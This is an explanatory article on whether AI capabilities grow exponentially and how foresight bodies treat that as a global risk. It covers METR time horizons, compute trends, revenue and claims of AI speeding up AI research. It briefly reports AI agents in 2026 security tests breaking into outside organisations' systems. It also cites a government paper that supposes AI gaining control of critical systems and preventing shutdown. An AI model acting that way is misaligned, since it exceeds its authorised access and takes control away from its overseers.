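# Exponential growth of artificial intelligence as a global risk, and how foresight bodies treat it

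## What do exponential growth, global risk and foresight mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Many researchers and officials consider it a major global danger, partly because it might improve faster than laws, safety research and public institutions can adapt. Governments and international bodies have responded in part with foresight, the structured study of several possible futures. For example, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five ways the years to 2030 could unfold, so that civil servants can test their plans against them.

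It is easy to confuse growth in AI's capabilities, growth in its use and growth in the harm it causes. AI systems can become more capable while few people use them, and their use can spread while their capabilities stay the same. Neither automatically causes harm. The ideas behind the debate are older than modern AI and apply equally to pond plants, bank accounts and wars.

### Exponential growth

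A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each equal period of time, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) explains the difference with the example of a miser. If he hides $10 under his mattress each year, his hoard grows linearly. If he puts $100 in a bank at 7 percent interest, it grows exponentially. He earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and a little over $8 in the third, because the interest also earns interest.

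An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double. Write T for that doubling time, N0 for the starting amount and N(t) for the amount after a time t. Then

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is simply the number of doublings so far. One doubling gives twice the starting amount and two give four times, but ten give 1,024 times and twenty give more than a million. To get from a yearly growth rate to a doubling time, divide 70 by the percentage: money at 7 percent doubles in about ten years, a population growing at 2 percent in about 35. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693. The shortcut works only for small rates. At 100 percent a year it gives 0.7 years, when the right answer is obviously one.)

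Meadows and her co-authors also retold a French children's riddle. A water lily on a pond doubles in size every day, and if nobody cuts it back, it will cover the whole pond in 30 days and choke everything else living in the water. The owner decides to wait until it covers half the pond before cutting it back. That happens on day 29, which leaves him one day to act.

By the same formula, the lily covers about 3 percent of the surface on day 25 and about a tenth of one percent on day 20, so an owner who inspects the pond two thirds of the way through the month sees open water. A bigger pond adds little time. One twice the size fills on day 31, and one four times the size on day 32.

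The riddle works because the doubling time never changes and the owner knows exactly how big his pond is. Real growth often slows towards a ceiling, tracing an S-curve, and occasionally runs faster than exponential for a while. Meadows and colleagues argued that every exponential curve is produced by a positive feedback loop, a chain of causes that closes on itself. For example, more people have more babies, who grow up and have babies themselves. Negative loops, such as deaths, counteract this growth. The observed curve reflects the balance between the two kinds of loop and changes shape when that balance shifts.

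Whether exponential growth does harm depends on what is growing, what it runs into, and how long people need to respond. The formula alone can't show this, because it describes the harmless growth of the savings account as accurately as the spread of the lily.

### Global, catastrophic and existential risks

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, publishes the most familiar definition of a global risk. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines one as the possibility of an event or condition that "would negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of what an economy produces. The Forum lists 33 risks. It gives no figure for "significant", and harm to any one of the three is enough, so a worldwide slump could qualify even if it killed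 nobody.

The same document separates global risks from what the World Economic Forum calls structural forces, which are long-term shifts that can change how fast and how far risks spread. Technological acceleration is one of the four forces, and the Forum ties it to exponential growth in computing power. Under this scheme, rapid technical progress is not a global risk, though something it brings about may be.

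A catastrophic risk is supposed to be worse than a global risk, though people disagree about the threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, puts it at roughly ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). Ten million people are about one in 800 of those now alive, so a disaster could meet this threshold while people still argued over whether it had struck a "significant proportion" of humanity. Catastrophic risks are therefore not simply the more severe global risks.

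The U.S. Code (2022) sets no numerical threshold for a global catastrophic risk, defining it as the risk of events severe enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The same statute defines existential risk separately and limits the term to human extinction.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had used a broader definition, which covered any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called horrors such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from them. A permanent worldwide tyranny could count as existential under his definition but not under the American statute, because people would survive it.

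People in public debate use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, called this perhaps the most confusing part of the discussion of AI risk, and suggested sorting crises by how far a state can still respond to them. That test is useful to a government planning what it could do in a crisis. But a state's ability to respond is a different measure from the death toll, so two people who both say "catastrophic" may mean quite different events.

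### Risk, deep uncertainty and two ways of looking ahead

Analysts generally define risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, as Baum notes. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ten million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, which an official can compare with the figure for floods or influenza. But if an event has never happened, there is no observed frequency from which to estimate its probability. If the annual chance could be anything from one in a hundred to one in a million, the expected deaths could be anything from 100,000 a year to ten, and a ranking of risks based on that figure would mostly reflect guesses.

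The Government Office for Science uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people know neither the outcome nor the range of possible outcomes. In its view, more data and better calculation can deal with risk but cannot resolve uncertainty. This is slightly too strong, because evidence does narrow some open questions. Experts can always give a percentage when asked, but there is no past record against which to check its accuracy. The term "global risk" covers both risk and uncertainty, because the World Economic Forum's definition requires only that an event be possible.

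Forecasting deals with risk. Forecasters project a past trend forward, often in high, middle and low versions. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, objects that such models rest on a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable the further ahead one looks. People who do foresight assume instead that the system itself may change. The manual shows the plausible futures as a cone that widens with time. The line through the middle is what happens if present trends continue, and the other futures spread out around it.

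The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, makes a similar case. Its *Futures and Foresight* criticises forecasts for projecting the future "in a linear way" that does not match reality. The word "linear" can mislead here, because a forecaster can also project an exponential curve. The pond owner who runs the lily formula forward has made a forecast, and it is a good one as long as the doubling time holds. Foresight means considering what could change the doubling time, such as a cold summer, a neighbour releasing a fish that eats lilies, or someone upstream letting fertiliser into the water. It also means looking for something the owner could do on day ten that he would not regret in any of these cases.

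The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of each AI scenario as out of scope, which is consistent with its view of uncertainty. But scenarios without probabilities cannot turn out wrong in the way a forecast can, and they do not show a minister with a limited budget which future to prepare for first. The office also concedes in its manual that it will be hard to prove afterwards that futures work led to a good idea or helped avoid a bad one. Foresight and forecasting work better together than as alternatives, and the OECD presents foresight as a complement to prediction.

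### What the methods produce

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Scanners look for developments that seem like background noise at first but may form a pattern once somebody connects them. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* calls these weak signals. The scan produces a list of emerging threats and opportunities, usually with a note on why each might matter.

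In a Delphi study, the organisers ask a panel of experts the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see how the group answered and may revise their answers. The study produces a group judgement and, just as usefully, a record of where the experts still disagree. Any agreement is only among the experts the organisers invited, and it may partly result from pressure to conform to the majority.

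A scenario exercise produces a few coherent stories about different futures. The simplest method combines two critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal but that nobody can yet settle. The Government Office for Science gives the example of whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed to one another, which together make four possible worlds. Officials then stress-test a policy by examining where it would fail in each world. Larger exercises use more uncertainties, so combinations that make no sense have to be removed.

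A national risk assessment is a government's official list of serious dangers, usually with a rating of likelihood and impact for each. Ministries use it to decide what to plan for and to compare dangers such as a pandemic and a power failure. Of these four products, it depends most on probabilities, so deep uncertainty causes it the most problems.

The United States has a similar assessment that looks beyond its own borders. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress on it every ten years. The law's examples of threats include asteroids, supervolcanoes and accidents with emerging technologies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND, uses the statute's wording for what counts as catastrophic. Reporting every ten years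 is frequent enough for supervolcanoes, but a technology can go through several generations of products in that time.

### Where foresight came from

Much of foresight began with military planning after the Second World War. At RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, Herman Kahn wrote out possible courses of a nuclear war step by step, because there was no past war between two nuclear-armed powers to extrapolate from. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method, also at RAND, in the 1950s. Companies later began using scenarios too. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, including Pierre Wack, were working with them by the early 1970s and had considered a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973.

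*The Limits to Growth* began with the Club of Rome, a group that grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968, when about thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and officials from ten countries gathered at the urging of the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei. The club turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Jay Forrester had developed a way to model systems as networks of feedback loops. Dennis Meadows's team there built a computer model of the world with five interlocking trends: population, industrialisation, malnutrition, the depletion of resources and damage to the environment. Meadows and his colleagues concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result was a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. They added that people could still change course, and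 that their chances would be better the sooner they began.

The book is an early and very influential case of experts treating exponential growth as a danger to the whole world. It applies the reasoning of the lily pond on a larger scale: a quantity keeps doubling as it approaches a limit, and responding takes time. The book openly describes its model as imperfect, oversimplified and unfinished. The model could not deal explicitly with peace, education or technological progress, which are major omissions over a century.

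They were also more careful about extrapolation than their reputation suggests. After projecting the incomes of ten large countries to the year 2000, they wrote that the figures would almost certainly not come true. But they also argued that anyone who rejects an extrapolation is assuming that something in the system will change, and ought to specify what, by how much and when.

The population forecast in *The Limits to Growth* shows how much a projection depends on whether the growth rate continues. The rate had risen so much that the doubling time of world population fell from nearly 250 years in 1650 to 33 years in 1970. The book projected about seven billion people by the turn of the century, barring a sharp rise in deaths. The world reached seven billion in 2011, about a decade late. Deaths had not risen sharply, but birth rates had fallen, and the growth rate, after climbing for three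 centuries, began to decline at about the time the book was written.

Governments took up the methods gradually. By the mid-1970s, the OECD was combining economic forecasts with more open-ended futures work. According to a UK Parliament briefing, the Horizon Scanning Centre in the Government Office for Science was helping in 2009 with a broad scan for the first annual update of Britain's National Security Strategy. In 2013 Sir Jon Day reviewed how British departments did this work, and government guidance still uses his definition of horizon scanning, which involves looking beyond the term of the current parliament. The Government Office for Science began its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, and by 2025 it was offering civil servants a one-hour online introduction to futures and a list of 35 approved suppliers for more difficult work.

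## Is AI growing exponentially?

AI is growing exponentially by several measures. The computation used to train AI models, the length of programming task the best models can finish, and the revenue of the companies that sell them have all multiplied by a large factor each year. The share of businesses that use AI has grown much more slowly. The data so far can't show how long any of this will last.

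### Inputs

To train a model, developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it gives good answers. The arithmetic this takes is called training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. The cost of training the most expensive models grew more slowly, by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016, partly because better chips do more arithmetic per dollar.

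Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, though its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. Researchers often multiply this efficiency gain by the growth in compute and call the product effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and the halving time is five months, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold and the halving time is 14 months, it grows about sevenfold. Growth is exponential in both cases, but after three years the amounts of effective compute differ by a factor of almost 50.

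Money is the obvious constraint on this growth. If training costs keep multiplying by 2.4 each year, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run today would spend about $8 billion on one in five years, and someone would have to judge that worthwhile. Growth in inputs also doesn't determine how fast capability grows. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), continued exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between.

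### How METR measures capability

Ordinary tests are a poor guide to the shape of growth because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new models, explains the method.

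In January 2026, METR introduced a version of its test with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has an answer a computer can check. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour for a task and another needs four, the result is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, its staff or outside experts estimate one.

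Each AI model then attempts every task several times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person a time t, the model's chance of success p is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit estimates h and β for each model. The chance of success is 50 percent when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80 percent horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

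Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, a gentle slope. On the fitted curve, the model has a 40 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours, and it still fails about one time in 50 at a task that takes a minute.

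Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this chart, and the slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, but it is often misread as the length of time a model can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR (2026) published a list of such misunderstandings by one of the researchers behind the measure, who also thought many people overstated its precision. A model with a 50 percent success rate at a given task length can still pass some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and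 had mixed results on the rest.

### One series, several doubling times

The horizons of some leading models look like this:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
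| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

The top three rows come from estimates that METR (2026) released in January. The others come from Metavert and include a later correction. The horizon grew about 200-fold in under three years.

The doubling time depends on the starting year. In the January release, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These rates correspond to less than fourfold, sevenfold and 17-fold growth per year. The 89-day estimate uses the shortest stretch of data.

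Part of the acceleration came from a change in the tasks METR used. On the earlier set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different trend.

Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months. Britain's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in May 2026 from METR's 80 percent time horizons, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. At the end of 2025, the institute put the doubling time on its own hacking tasks at roughly eight months, but by May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend.

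### Why the newest figures are the least certain

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the length at which it succeeds half the time, and it is running out of them. None of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had human timings for five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

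Small choices in the analysis also matter more when a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the set. In March 2026, METR found that its fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves. The penalty made every curve too shallow, and for a strong model a shallower curve reaches the 50 percent mark at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

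In one METR (2026) experiment, a statistician changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved its performance, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original curve was flatter because of a few failures on easy tasks, and without them it could drop more steeply. In another experiment, METR removed the tasks whose text is public, in case the model had seen them in training, and the horizon fell to about seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

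METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, reran the numbers to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error, because METR may have had stronger people doing the harder tasks.

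There is already evidence that human time is an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models made the easier gain between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the uneven measure may account for some of the growth in those two years, but it can't explain the growth since then.

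### From test tasks to real work

Critics object more to what METR measures than to its statistics. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin complains that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR has acknowledged many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. In its tests, a computer marks the answers, nobody has to negotiate with colleagues, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. The human times are also those of people new to a project, who usually take longer than employees who know it well.

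In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that 50 percent is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. An employer would care about the difference between 12 hours and 70 minutes, but this concerns the level of ability more than its growth. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent, and it has also found exponential growth in other fields, though with much longer or shorter horizons.

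A harder challenge comes from figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their AI systems perform in the companies' own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to calculate an 80 percent horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI number to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates in METR's units were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

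A fixed thirty-three-fold gap would only delay progress by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, and researchers may give better models harder jobs, which would hold the success rate down. Still, the figures come from the kind of messy work that METR's tasks leave out, and they are a good reason not to treat METR's trend as the growth rate of useful labour.

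### The straight line on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Since 2024, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 to 15 points a year. Someone who saw only this index might conclude that AI is growing linearly.

However, Epoch AI chose the scale of this index when it assigned 130 points to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It could have chosen other numbers, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 80. Earthquake magnitudes work similarly. Each extra point means ten times as much ground movement, so if magnitudes rose by one point a year, the shaking would grow exponentially.

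Naam mentions a rule of thumb for converting the index into hours. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 percent horizon corresponded to about five ECI points. If a model scores D points more than another, its horizon H is roughly

H = H0 × 2^(D/5)

where H0 is the other model's horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times and grows eightfold, with a doubling time of four months. At 14 points, the doubling time is 4.3 months. The same progress is a straight line in points and an exponential curve in hours. Hours have the advantage of meaning something outside the test, so the question of whether capability grows exponentially makes more sense in that unit. But the conversion only describes models METR could measure, and Naam's complaint is precisely that people extend it to newer models and real work.

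### Use: revenue and adoption

Revenue has grown at least as fast as the inputs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

That looks faster than exponential, but it can happen without any company's growth rate rising. Todd notes that OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share of it. Whether the total's growth rate keeps rising depends on whether Anthropic can still grow tenfold a year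 once it makes up most of the total.

Adoption is growing far more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If that growth were exponential, the share would take more than two years to double. The growth also couldn't stay exponential for long, because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

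The two trends are compatible because they measure different things. A firm that buys one subscription and a firm that runs thousands of AI agents each count once in the adoption figure, but the second pays far more. Revenue can multiply while adoption rises slowly if existing customers use AI more heavily. Revenue also includes consumer spending and depends on prices.

### Exponential, S-curve or something faster

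The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the moment when the quantity reaches half of it, and r sets the speed. Long before m, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with a doubling time of 0.693/r. The S-curve falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10 percent of the ceiling it is 10 percent lower. The exponential is not twice as high as the S-curve until m, when the S-curve is halfway to the ceiling and the exponential has reached it.

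METR's measurements are often uncertain by about a factor of two, so a single measurement might not reveal a slowdown until the horizon was already about halfway to its limit. Measuring many models helps, but less if the measurements share the same errors.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that AI capabilities follow an S-curve. In its model of METR's data, S-shaped growth fits better than exponential growth and levels off in the near future unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem before answering. The paper also reports that its model fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, but it acknowledges that this comparison isn't rigorous because its model has more parameters, which make past data easier to fit.

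METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown. It argues that with data from only the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular forecast of a plateau, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. In November 2026, METR extended its chart with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, so performance on tasks a computer can mark had not plateaued.

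Growth can also run faster than exponential. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest formula is

N(t) = C / (s − t)

where C is a constant and s is a fixed date. N doubles each time the remaining time until s halves. With 24 months to go, the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after takes six and the one after that three. The formula gives infinity at s, which no real quantity reaches, so something has to interrupt the growth before then.

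METR's shrinking doubling times (196, 131 and 89 days) could be the start of such a curve, or they could reflect a single switch, around 2024, from a slower exponential to a faster one. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the series since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. For models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a steady exponential, two faster-than-exponential curves and one that levels off all fit about equally well. Their projections for later years differ widely, so extending the trend requires an assumption about what drives it.

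### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is the most plausible cause of faster-than-exponential growth. *From AGI to ASI* names it as the factor that could cause hyperbolic growth. It can begin before AI research is fully automated, since models can already help prepare training data for their successors.

AI companies report that their models are doing more of their AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and having models lead more tasks doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster.

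Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this threshold and invited METR to check. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found that the report's staff survey offered little evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

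Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and in November published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Rodriguez, METR credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

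This was more than some specialists had expected. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Informal polls may well exaggerate, but individuals could be 12 times as productive while the company as a whole is only twice as productive. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go about twice as fast. The unchanged part, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, would then take up most of the working time.

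The public can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and said this evidence could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

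Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with competitors that had been ahead. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The disagreement is over how much of the gain would remain after subtracting the effect of all these inputs, which the redactions make hard for outsiders to calculate.

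Even if METR is right, its result is a doubling in pace over one year at one company. Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A single bend like this would mean a faster exponential. Recursive improvement strong enough to produce hyperbolic growth should keep making the line steeper, but one year of data, ending with three unreleased models, is too little to show whether that is happening. Zvi acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and its rate otherwise didn't change.

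METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this result, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Its November tests suggest that deciding what is worth finding out may be a bottleneck. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires that kind of judgment, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

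## Why would fast growth make AI a distinct global risk?

Many technologies have improved exponentially without anyone treating them as a danger to the world. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades (engineers call this Moore's law), and the main result was better computers. People who think AI is different usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI's capabilities are growing fast.
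2. More capable AI is more hazardous, because people can misuse it, because it can malfunction, and because it can disrupt society even when it works properly.
3. Laws and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves.
4. People underestimate exponential growth, so they act on warnings too late.
5. AI can speed up its own development and the development of other dangerous technologies.

If all five premises hold, AI becomes dangerous faster than people can make it safe, and the gap keeps widening. The first four could also apply to other technologies. The fifth does the most to distinguish AI from them and is the hardest to test.

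### Fast growth alone proves little

METR's measurements support the first premise for software tasks that a computer can mark, but nobody knows how long the growth will last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-curve to the same data, and on that curve growth has already passed its steepest point.

Even if the trend continues, the numbers are easy to overinterpret. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a doubling time of seven months to project that AI will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. If capability here means METR's time horizon, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would become about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. An AI that can finish a seven-week project would be very useful, but it is unclear what it would mean to call it 5,000 times as capable, let alone 5,000 times as dangerous. The paper leaves open whether the trend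 applies to real-world tasks.

### From capability to harm

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 research paper that does not set policy, supports the second premise with some reservations. It expects future AI to pose the same risks as today's, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud and easier access to harmful information, but potentially with larger scale and impact. For example, a con artist who once wrote to one victim at a time could use a capable model to hold thousands of conversations at once.

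However, the UK government paper stresses that risk depends not only on a model's capability but also on who has access to it, who owns it, what safety measures exist, and how states and the public behave. The paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and prevent people from switching them off.

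The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that technology changes society slowly because people have to find uses for it and reorganise their work around it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts AI's transformative effects decades away. He says there is work to do on catastrophic risk but "we're on track".

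In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes one reason her co-author, Arvind Narayanan, expects slow progress. The developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to see it fail in real conditions before they can fix it. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects. The slow growth in the share of American firms using AI is consistent with this view.

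The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years, AI will start improving itself in a loop and become so capable that estimates based on past technologies no longer matter. This reply depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such a loop will start.

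A simpler reply is that some harms don't require wide adoption. The objection is strong for mass unemployment, because AI can't replace workers at firms that don't use it. But a single criminal group can misuse a model that few others have, and a model can malfunction before its developer has sold it to anyone. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in security tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Slow adoption gives society more time to deal with economic disruption, but it offers much less protection from misuse or accidents involving the most advanced models.

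Defences may also grow. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. The risk then depends on the ratio of attackers' abilities to defenders', which falls if defenders improve faster. If attackers' abilities doubled every four months and defenders' every five, then after three years attackers would be 512 times as capable as they were and defenders 147 times. The attackers' relative advantage would have grown only about 3.5-fold.

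Whether defenders can keep up with attackers depends on more than their relative capabilities. A software company can write a repair in an hour and then wait months for its customers to install it, while an attacker needs only one who hasn't done so. Defence against a new disease requires factories and clinics, whose capacity doesn't double every few months. Growing defences weaken the argument for a distinct risk most in software, where defenders can immediately use the same tools as attackers, and least where protection depends on physical work.

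### The pacing problem

The pacing problem arises when a technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. The World Economic Forum's *Complex risks in the changing world* (2024) uses the EU's AI Act as its example and claims that models could become 1,000 times as complex during such a legislative process.

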